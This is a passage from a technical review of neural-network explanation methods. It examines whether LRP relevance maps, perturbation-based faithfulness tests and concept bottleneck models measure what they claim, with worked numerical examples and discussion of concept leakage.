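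This result does not apply to the z-plus rule because its root points change with the input. The root point for h₂ keeps the current value of x₁, so it changes whenever x₁ does. The relevance passed to the next layer down then includes a term for how quickly the root point changes. The theory places no limit on that rate, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

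Even for a single neuron, the choice of root point can change the relevance shares greatly. For inputs of 1 and 2 and no bias, h₂ has a relevance of 3. The point (104, 52) is a valid root, because −104 + 2 × 52 = 0. Multiplying each slope by the input's difference from this point gives x₁ a share of 103 and x₂ a share of −100, which still add up to 3. Choosing a root point near the input, as advised, excludes this absurd answer but still allows several of the rules compared earlier, which differ even in the sign of x₁'s share.

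Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add higher-order derivatives to the calculation, up to order n in a network with n layers. Sixt and Landgraf see no solution within the theory. They also point out that Montavon and colleagues, in a 2019 overview of LRP, advise users to ask what kind of explanation a person finds most understandable. Choosing a rule this way favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

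The Deep Taylor derivation therefore yields candidate rules but does not guarantee that they are faithful. A rule may still prove accurate when researchers test it against changes to a trained model. For example, relevance patching closely matches activation patching in GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, which is evidence for the rules used there even if Deep Taylor theory is unsound.

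## Whether relevance maps mark the inputs that matter

Much of the numerical evidence for LRP comes from perturbation tests, which remove the highest-ranked inputs and measure how quickly the prediction changes.

### The perturbation test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a version of the test for colour photographs:

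1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, are gone.
4. Average the drop in score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

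AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a large AOPC.

In the four-pixel classifier, we can remove a pixel by turning it black. The table compares the ranking from gradient × input, its reverse, and the ranking from the faulty map that split the logit according to size alone.

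| Ranking | "Left bar" logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.8, 1.0, −0.3, −0.2, 0 | 2.14 |
| Size alone | 2.8, 1.0, −0.3, −0.1, 0 | 2.12 |
| Reverse of gradient × input | 2.8, 3.2, 3.4, 1.8, 0 | 0.56 |

The test easily rejects the reversed ranking but hardly penalises the faulty map, which marks the right-hand pixels as evidence for a left bar. If we stopped after two removals, the faulty map would score the same as gradient × input. The AOPC depends only on the order of the inputs, or only on the top of that order if the test stops early.

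Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradient size, a random order, and deconvolution, which sends the output backward through the network's weights and discards negative signals. They used two existing classifiers and 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, gradient size did worse than a random order. The researchers suggest that these photographs differed too much from the classifier's training images for its gradients to be meaningful.

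All five researchers had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, although they did not modify the classifiers or tune LRP's parameters. A more serious limitation is that they did not test gradient × input. One of their LRP variants was LRP-ε with ε = 0.01, which should be close to gradient × input in a ReLU network. Some of LRP's advantage over the gradient may therefore come from multiplying by the input.

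In Binder and colleagues' perturbation test, several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did Guided Backpropagation, even though its maps do not depend on the network's last layer. A map can therefore score well on this test without depending on the class it is meant to explain.

### Inputs whose effects depend on each other

The perturbation test also cannot choose between LRP-0 and z-plus on the network with two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 2, LRP-0 gives relevances of 3 and 2, while z-plus gives 2 and 3. These are the outputs with and without each input:

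| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever input goes first, the output falls from 5 to 4 and then to 0. The AOPC is 2 for both rankings.

This happens because each input supports one hidden neuron and suppresses the other. Adding x₁ to an empty input raises the output by 4. Adding it when x₂ is already present raises the output by only 1, because x₁ then also reduces h₂. Averaging 4 and 1 gives x₁ a Shapley value of 2.5 with a baseline of zero, and x₂ has the same value. The Wells Fargo group proposed the same averaging over orders for loan decisions.

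The effects of removing one input at a time add up to 2, but the output is 5, so no map that conserves relevance can match those effects. Infidelity, a measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, shows this mismatch. It is the squared difference between the total relevance of the removed inputs and the actual change in the output, averaged over several removals. Lower values are better.

| Map | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, also removing both |
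|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| z-plus | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Single-removal effects | 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |

The last map goes from best to worst when the comparison includes the removal of both inputs. LRP-0 and z-plus remain tied, so neither version of the comparison supports one rule over the other.

Shapley values are also an imperfect standard for judging relevance maps. In the earlier loan example, two factors raised the applicant's logit by 4 only when they occurred together, and each had a Shapley value of 2. Shanklin and colleagues contrast this with a penalty that applies if either factor is adverse. If that penalty is also 4, the Shapley values are again 2 and 2, but correcting only one factor changes nothing, whereas in the original example it removed the whole 4. An applicant therefore can't tell from the Shapley values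 whether correcting one factor would be enough.

### What to put in place of a removed input

An image cannot have a hole in it, so every removal is really a replacement. The choice of replacement value can decide which input appears to matter, even in the two-input network:

| Replacement value | Output after replacing x₁ | Output after replacing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |

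With a replacement value of 1, only x₂ matters. With a value of 2, only x₁ does, and replacing it raises the output.

Samek and colleagues replaced patches with random colours because they considered a region relevant if arbitrary changes to it lower the score. But a photograph with squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training set, so its score may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost evidence. Binder and colleagues took their replacement patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the altered images more natural. LRP did well with both kinds of replacement, so its advantage over the gradient does not depend on coloured noise. Blurring leaves some information behind, though. A blurred patch of sky still looks like sky, so the test may understate how much the classifier relies on the sky.

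Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image. It then trains a new network on the altered images, so its training data includes the same kind of gaps as the test images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

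Retraining changes what the test measures, though. If ROAR removed the source tags from all the PASCAL horse photographs, a new classifier could learn to recognise the horses themselves and remain accurate. The tags would then seem not to have mattered, although the original Fisher vector classifier relied on them. Accuracy can also fall less than expected from the lost information if the removed pixels form the outline of a horse, because the new network can recognise the outline.

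ROAR can therefore show whether a map marks information useful for the task, but it is poor evidence about what a particular network used. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness tests because it changes the model as well as the input.

### Inputs that help without being informative

Even with a perfect replacement value, the word "matters" would still be ambiguous. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) examines suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical relationship with the target but still improve predictions. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

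A simple example has a target Y, an unrelated quantity X₂, and a measurement X₁ = Y − X₂. Adding the two inputs, X₁ and X₂, recovers the target exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2, and LRP-0 divides the output of 1 into −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. The only positive relevance therefore goes to X₂, which carries no information about the target by itself.

A perturbation test would confirm this map, because setting X₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2. But the test changes only X₂, whereas in the real world X₁ would change with it and the output would stay at 1. If Y can only be 1 or −1, the altered input could never occur. Haufe and colleagues therefore list pixel flipping, a form of perturbation test, alongside LRP, Shapley values and integrated gradients as methods that assign importance to suppressors.

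A relevance of 3 can still be faithful, because the model does add X₂ to its total. But it would be a mistake to conclude that X₂ predicts the target, or that changing it in the world would change the outcome. An auditor could make a similar mistake about a protected attribute such as sex. High relevance might mean that the model bases its decision on the attribute, or that it uses the attribute to correct another measurement. Neither a relevance map nor a perturbation test can distinguish these cases without information about how the inputs are related. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the question an explanation should answer, then test methods on data where they know the answer.

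### Tests with known answers

Arras, Osman and Samek built such a test in *CLEVR-XAI* (2022), using questions about objects in the computer-generated scenes of geometric shapes mentioned earlier. For a question about the colour of a particular sphere, the program that drew the scene can supply a mask of exactly the pixels that show the sphere. The test compares relevance maps with these masks, so it does not require removing anything from the images.

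Researchers found that z-plus maps highlighted the target objects particularly well. This seemed to contradict the finding that these maps lose information about a network's upper layers. The researchers suggested that the loss might become serious only in very deep networks.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. Its maps changed visibly with the question but not with the answer. The researchers scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, then compared 1,000 maps in each condition. About ten times as many pixels differed by close to 1 when the question changed as when the answer changed.

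The network's design explains why z-plus finds the right object even though its relevance map no longer depends on which answer it is explaining. The convolutional layers divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid of locations. The next part of the network processes all 4,096 ordered pairs of locations, each combined with a numerical representation of the question. Training aligns this representation with the image features, so locations that match the question produce stronger activations, which guide z-plus to the right object.

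The relevance maps therefore do match the masks well. Relevance can correctly stay on the same object when the answer changes from "sphere" to "cube", since the network needs that object to decide between them. But a test that scores only the location of the relevance cannot detect that the details within the map do not depend on the answer.

The masks also mark the object the question is about, but a network may reach the right answer using other parts of the image. If it identified a sphere from its shadow, a faithful map would highlight the shadow and receive a lower score. High accuracy makes such shortcuts less likely but does not rule them out, as the source tags in PASCAL show.

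### Changing the map but not the prediction

In a ReLU network, a tiny change to the input can switch a neuron on or off, which abruptly changes the output's slopes and can affect the relevance map. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs the larger of its two inputs when both are positive.

| Inputs | Output | LRP-0 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
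| 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0, 1 | 0.99, 0.01 |

Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the LRP-0 relevance from x₁ to x₂ without changing the output. The z-plus map barely changes, but it is also misleading, which shows that a stable map can be unfaithful. In the bottom row, raising x₂ slightly would raise the output and raising x₁ slightly would not change it, yet the map gives x₁ 99% of the relevance.

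Dombrowski and colleagues showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019) that an attacker can exploit this kind of sensitivity. They altered photographs in ways a person would hardly notice, which left the classifier's output almost the same but made the explanation resemble a map they had chosen in advance. The attack worked on several explanation methods, including LRP. A bank or hospital that relied on such maps could receive a reassuring explanation for a decision made on quite different grounds.

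They traced the problem to the way the network's output curves as the input changes, and proposed smoothing the network when computing the explanation. Their defence replaces ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

which bends gradually instead of having a sharp corner. A smaller β makes the bend more gradual. If we replace the second ReLU in the small network with softplus and set β to 10, gradient × input gives 0.52 and 0.47 for the top row of the table and 0.47 and 0.52 for the bottom row. The attacker's small change now has only a small effect.

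However, the explanation describes a slightly different network, whose output is 1.06 instead of 1.00. The smoothed network's map also divides the relevance almost equally, although the original output depends on only one of the inputs at each point. Someone checking for manipulation may prefer the stable map, while someone studying this exact input may want to know that the network is close to switching from one input to another.

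### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the output would respond to a change in one input. Their results concern methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If a model just adds up separate functions of each input, every input receives what its own function would receive alone.

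Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem implies that with such methods, a user cannot in general do better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the output depends on that input.

Two models with a single input illustrate why. Model A computes x. Model B computes 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.75), which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, and the user cannot tell from the attribution which model it came from.

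The theorem assumes a class of models that can combine almost any behaviour near the input with almost any behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. It measures a user's performance by the worst case in that class, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about the networks they actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address that with experiments on eight standard data sets, where complete and linear methods also failed to reveal how models would respond.

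LRP does not straightforwardly meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires completeness for every baseline, but LRP does not take one. The z-plus rule also violates linearity. In the earlier network that computes ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(v), the output equals u for all non-negative inputs, so v should receive no relevance, but z-plus gives it 0.5.

The theorem does not cover z-plus, but z-plus has the same underlying problem. If we build models A and B as ReLU networks, z-plus assigns the input a relevance of 1 in both. LRP-0 distinguishes them because, in model B, it assigns −2 to the input and the remaining 3 to the bias. The −2 is the slope multiplied by the input, and its sign correctly shows that raising the input would lower the output. LRP-0 can show this only because the input's relevance does not equal the output. Conservation, which LRP's developers introduced to make relevance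 meaningful, is thus in tension with predicting the effect of changing the input.

The slope is also reliable only for small changes. Lowering model B's input from 1 to 0.5 leaves the output at 1, but extrapolating from the slope gives 2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they cut the source tag out of horse photographs, and the relevance map was still useful for showing them what to cut.

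### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Running the model directly still leaves a choice of which changes to try. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity. The other two use only the inputs that an explanation ranks highest:

- **Sufficiency** measures how far the score drops when only those inputs remain. A small drop is better.
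- **Comprehensiveness** measures how far the score drops after their removal. A large drop is better.

The example model has four inputs and scores 20 when all four are present. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two inputs, and infidelity removes one input at a time.

| Relevance of inputs 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
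|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but it is the worst on the other two measures. Inputs 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, yet keeping only those two gives a score of just 1, while keeping only inputs 3 and 4 gives 6.

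Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure tests a different claim, so none is simply wrong. Inputs can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, and a list of relevances does not show which of the two applies. A developer should test sufficiency to learn whether a source tag alone can produce the answer "horse", and comprehensiveness to learn whether the classifier would still recognise horses without the tag.

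In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about finding one best explanation. They give formulas for ten measures, including the AOPC test, and acknowledge that these often conflict. But they prove that one map would be best on all ten if its relevances tracked the effects of removing every possible group of inputs as closely as their theorem requires.

The four-input model shows how hard that condition is to meet. Removing inputs 1 to 4 individually lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the ideal map would have to rank them in that order, which gives inputs 1 and 2 more combined relevance than inputs 3 and 4. But removing 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 14, while removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, so the map would also have to give 3 and 4 more combined relevance. No map can do both, so the promised best explanation does not exist for this model.

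Guo and colleagues also trained a separate network to produce explanations, and it achieved the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks. However, they had used the same ten measures to select the explanations it learned from. As with the LRP rules in the single-cell study, high scores on measures that guided the design are weak evidence of faithfulness in general. Their network also produces each new explanation without using the model it explains, so if the model changed, the explanations would stay the same until the network was retrained.

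## Whether a concept score means what its name says

A CBM's concept scores show exactly what its last step used, but they may contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. Almudévar and colleagues warned about this problem, which is called leakage.

### Leakage through a single score

Suppose a CBM has one concept, "wing bar", and must tell apart two bird species, A and B, that both have wing bars. A photograph of A scores 0.9 and a photograph of B scores 0.8. Anyone reading these scores sees "present" in both cases. But the label predictor computes

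100 × (score − 0.85)

and answers A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. The photograph of A gives +5 and the photograph of B gives −5, so the model gets both right. The wing bar can't have helped, because both birds have one. The model tells the species apart by the gap between 0.9 and 0.8.

Rounding both scores to 1 removes the gap, so both photographs give +15 and the model answers A for both. The same thing happens when an expert sees the wing bar in the photograph of B and enters a 1. The expert's value is correct, but it changes the model's answer from B, which was right, to A.

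Joint training can easily produce such scores. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.22 for a score of 0.8. Lowering the score for species B from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.12 to the concept loss, which is multiplied by its weight λ. With λ = 0.01, this adds about 0.001 to the total loss. If B had also scored 0.9, the model would have given the wrong species a probability of 99.3%, for a label loss of 5.0. At 0.8, the label loss is 0.007. The lower score thus reduces the total loss by about 5, and it would still reduce the total with λ = 1. The concept loss depends only on how far a score is from its concept's true value, so there is no penalty for other information that someone could work out from the score.

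### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained each CBM with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared it with a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. A CBM that passes on only its concept should predict the grade about as well as the oracle.

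| Model | Error with one concept, best to worst | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CBM, sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| CBM, independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint CBM did far better than the oracle, and with only one concept it came close to its accuracy with ten. It did best, with an error of 0.44, on a concept whose true value was among the least useful and gave the oracle an error of 0.80. The model's score for that concept must have carried information about the grade that the concept itself does not contain. These models used λ = 1, so an unusually small weight on the concept loss was not the cause.

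Margeloiu and colleagues also used integrated gradients to measure how much each concept mattered in predicting a bird's species. They compared the models' results using R², which is 1 when two sets of values agree perfectly. R² was 0.47 between the oracle and the sequential CBM, 0.24 between the oracle and the joint CBM, and only 0.07 between the two CBMs. A reader using a CBM to learn which features distinguish two species would therefore get a different answer depending on how it was trained.

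They concluded that independent training may be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. They considered the sequential CBM's errors similar to the oracle's, and reasoned that the model has no incentive to put the label into its concept scores because it learns the concepts before it sees any labels. However, the sequential CBM beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other. The advantage is small, but it suggests that some information gets into the concept scores even without an incentive.

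### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always zero. Odd and even digits were equally common, so predictions based only on the true concepts would be 50% accurate. A sequentially trained CBM reached 69% accuracy.

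This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score for "is a 4" may be slightly higher, even if both scores are close to zero. The label predictor can use such differences to reconstruct part of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by finding the direction along which the digit images vary most. Using only an image's position along that direction, they could tell odd from even 86% of the time. That position correlated with the two concept scores at −0.72 and −0.67.

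Concept scores can predict a label even when the concepts are meaningless. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two, with the concept true on one side and false on the other. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even, once from the concepts' 0-or-1 values and once from a trained concept predictor's scores.

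| Random concepts | Accuracy from 0-or-1 values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model given all 784 pixels reached 99%. The scores always did better than the 0-or-1 values, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the 0-or-1 values also became more useful than one might expect, so rounding does not fully solve the problem. But this is arguably not leakage, since a true 0-or-1 value contains nothing beyond its concept, and a hundred arbitrary facts about an image add up to a fairly detailed description of it.

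Accuracy can even depend on minor design details. In an artificial task with three concepts, the true concepts predicted the label correctly 74.5% of the time, while the scores of a sequential CBM did so 95.9% of the time. When Mahinpei and colleagues restricted the same kind of scores to the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, even though the relationship between the concepts and the label had not changed.

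A doctor could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a CBM that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for "increased tremors". The score might be an excellent predictor even if tremors and Parkinson's are not strongly related in the data, because it could contain other information that predicts the disease.

### When a concept is missing from the list

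Leakage is especially useful to a model when its concepts leave out something the task requires. Mahinpei and colleagues created data from three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The task was to decide whether at least two of them were positive, but the only concepts were "x is positive" and "y is positive".

The true values of these two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on z, and a model given only those values has to guess. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which a network trained on the true values achieved. The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less.

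The researchers then used the AUC to measure how well each score predicted the other concepts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so an uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5. The scores for x and y predicted whether z was positive with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, although z was independent of x and y and had no labels.

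Even when a CBM included all three concepts, its scores were not pure. Each score still predicted the others with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, and the label predictor appeared to give x more importance than it really had. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried a CBM with two labelled concepts and a spare neuron for the third, but the neuron did not reliably learn it.

### Where concept predictors look

The experiments so far compare the information in a score with the information in its concept. A more direct check is to find which part of the image produced the score. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences an output, for the concept predictors of their bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three mapping methods highlighted the leg. The jointly and independently trained models gave similar results,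 on photographs where both had predicted the concept correctly.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used LRP for the same purpose. The maps often assigned relevance to the eye regardless of the concept, and a model could predict bill length without needing visual information from the bill. The study warns that a single map can be misleading. A map for "eye color" that highlights the eye looks right on its own, but the maps for other concepts highlight the eye too.

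This behaviour is unsurprising, because CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. A model that recognises a sparrow's species from its head alone can predict the correct leg labels, even when a branch hides the leg.

Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept predictors. Two concepts may have similar maps because of the mapping method rather than the model, as with the z-plus maps for a cat and a dog.

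*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes that explanation less likely, at least for its own models. It compared different versions of the concept labels for CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. When every image of a class had the same concept labels, the maps for all the concepts were very similar. Otherwise the maps showed distinctly different features for different concepts, which suggests that the labels caused the change.

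### Concepts that always occur together

Training on labels for whole classes is an extreme case of a more general problem. Suppose that every bird with a red crown in the training photographs also has a hooked beak, and no other bird has either. The two concepts then have identical labels, so the concept loss is the same whether the beak score depends on the beak, on the crown or on both. Test photographs from the same source won't reveal the difference. Users need a separate beak score for birds that have only one of the two features, such as a red crown with a straight beak, but a score that depends on the crown can be wrong for those birds.

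Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, studied this without relying on saliency maps. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it. For "red fruit" in a photograph of a kitchen, this would be the pixels that show the fruit. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside the region leave its score unchanged. They measure this in three ways:

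- **Worst-case changes.** They alter everything outside the region so as to move the score as far as possible, and average the largest movement over all concepts. If new pixels in the sky can lower a wing-bar score from 0.9 to 0.3, that concept contributes 0.6.
- **Real images.** They compare an image with others that have the same true value for the concept, and record the largest difference in score.
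- **Masking.** They cover the region of an unrelated concept with a constant value and measure how far the score moves. They compare this with the effect of covering the concept's own region.

Each measure has a weakness. Worst-case changes can produce images unlike any the model would receive in practice. Masking has the same problem to a lesser degree, and it requires someone to mark where each concept is. Comparing real images avoids both problems but does not keep the local region fixed. One photograph may show a bold wing bar and another a faint one, so their scores can differ even if the model uses only the wing.

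Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models used in practice fail to respect locality because their concept predictors cannot always distinguish one concept from another. This happened even when the data contained no shortcuts, so removing misleading correlations from the training set may not be enough to prevent it.

They stress that leakage and a failure of locality are different problems. A wing-bar score that depends on the thickness of the bar uses only the wing, but it leaks if thickness helps to identify the species. A score that shifts with the colour of the sky violates locality even if the sky doesn't help to identify the species. A concept predictor can therefore pass a test for either problem and still have the other.

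### How much information leaks

Several groups have tried to express leakage as a number. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the list of true concepts and ĉ the list of concept scores. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the uncertainty about the label that remains when someone knows the true concepts, minus what remains when they also know the scores. In the wing-bar example, with both species equally common, knowing that the bird has a wing bar leaves one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. After rounding, the leakage is zero.

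These entropies are unknown for real models, so Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to estimate them. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. The difference between their average losses is an estimate of the difference between the entropies.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much information leaked. The estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly all settings, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The researchers attribute these to noise and the limits of the implementation, and consider the overall trend more meaningful than any single value.

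Even with better estimation, the measure would also miss cases where one concept's score depends on another concept. Suppose a beak score depends on whether the crown is red. Anyone who knows the true concepts already knows whether it is, so they learn nothing new from the score and the formula gives zero. But the dependence can still undermine an intervention. In the earlier example with three concepts, a beak score of 0.2 added 0.6 to the total for species B. If that 0.2 came entirely from the red crown, an expert who corrected the crown to "absent" would leave the 0.6 in place, so the total would still include the effect of a crown the expert had ruled out.

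Parisini and colleagues use two measures, which between them cover both problems:

- **Concepts-task leakage (CTL)** is the unintended information that concept scores carry about the final label.
- **Interconcept leakage (ICL)** is the unintended information that a concept's score carries about the other concepts.

The word "unintended" matters because real concepts are often related. A bird with black wings is more likely to have a black tail, so even a perfect wing score would help predict whether the tail is black. An AUC of 0.5 was the right standard for a pure score in the experiment with x, y and z only because the three numbers were independent.

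CTL would detect the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 in the wing-bar example, and ICL would detect that the beak score depends on the crown. ICL covers only concepts on the list, so if tail length were not listed, ICL would not detect that a wing-bar score also reflects it. CTL would detect this only if tail length helped to identify the species. Neither measure shows which part of the image the information came from.

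The main advantage of CTL and ICL is that Parisini and colleagues checked them against interventions, in which someone corrects the model's concepts. They report that both measures strongly predict how models behave after these corrections, and that both are more robust and reliable than existing alternatives. Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure mainly against leakage they had built into synthetic data. This shows that the measure responds to leakage, but it doesn't show whether a high value means that corrections will fail.

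*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) defines leakage differently, as occurring when relevant information does not support a decision. Its Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC) measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the decision. A model that uses "is a 4" to decide whether a 9 is odd should have a high ICC. The wing-bar model could have a low ICC if wing bars count as relevant to the species, because ICC measures which concepts a decision uses, not what else their scores contain. A low ICC therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting a relevant concept will help.

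Schoen and colleagues call ICC the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, but this is true at most for leakage as they define it. They also report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image data sets using only relevant concepts that support the decision. This shows that accurate models do not need irrelevant concepts, but the relevant ones could still leak information.

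### Leakage in concept embedding models

The vectors in concept embedding models (CEMs) allow more leakage than single scores do. In the 2025 version of their paper, Parisini and colleagues report strong evidence that CEMs leak substantially regardless of training settings. The version published in 2026 describes concepts-task leakage as part of the design. But the researchers also found interconcept leakage, which is harder to justify. If the vector for "hooked beak" also encodes information about the crown, a user cannot attribute its effect on the prediction to the beak alone.

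This seems to conflict with the finding by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that correcting concepts helped CEMs far more than CBMs on the celebrity photographs. If leakage predicts failed interventions, CEMs should have benefited less, because they leak more.

Part of the answer is that a correction can remove less information from a CEM. In the wing-bar example, entering a 1 overwrites the score and deletes the information that distinguished the two species. In a CEM, setting a concept's probability to 1 selects its presence vector, which the network has computed from the image. If that vector is (3, 1) for a photograph of A and (3, −1) for a photograph of B, the label predictor can still tell them apart after an expert has confirmed the concept in both. Training also prepares a CEM's label predictor for such corrections.

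An expert's corrections can therefore make a CEM more accurate even if its answers still depend on information the expert cannot see. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also argues that leakage does not rule out useful interventions. Measuring accuracy after correction is a good way to test whether experts can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't reliably show whether the named concepts explain those answers.

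## Whether leakage should be removed

Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. But a concept list often leaves out something the task requires, and the leaked information may then be what makes the model accurate.

### Two species with the same listed concepts

Suppose the wing-bar model must also recognise a third species, C, which has no wing bar. The three species are equally common. A and B differ only in tail length, which is not on the concept list. A model that uses only the true value of "wing bar" identifies every C but has to guess between A and B, so its best possible accuracy is 67%.

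To do better, the model needs information about the tail. It can pass this information through a separate, unnamed channel or hide it in the wing-bar score. For a photograph of B, the options compare as follows:

| Where the tail information goes | Answer | Answer after an expert confirms the wing bar |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A or B at random | A or B at random |
| A separate channel | B | B |
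| The wing-bar score (0.9 for A, 0.8 for B) | B | A |

The leaky score shows a reader only that the bird has a wing bar. A separate channel would show that the model used something other than the wing bar to choose between A and B.

### Yes-or-no concepts and a declared side channel

The most direct remedy is to let the label predictor accept only yes-or-no values, known as hard concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), describe how such a model handles uncertainty. It averages the label predictor's answers over the possible concept values:

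p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | c)

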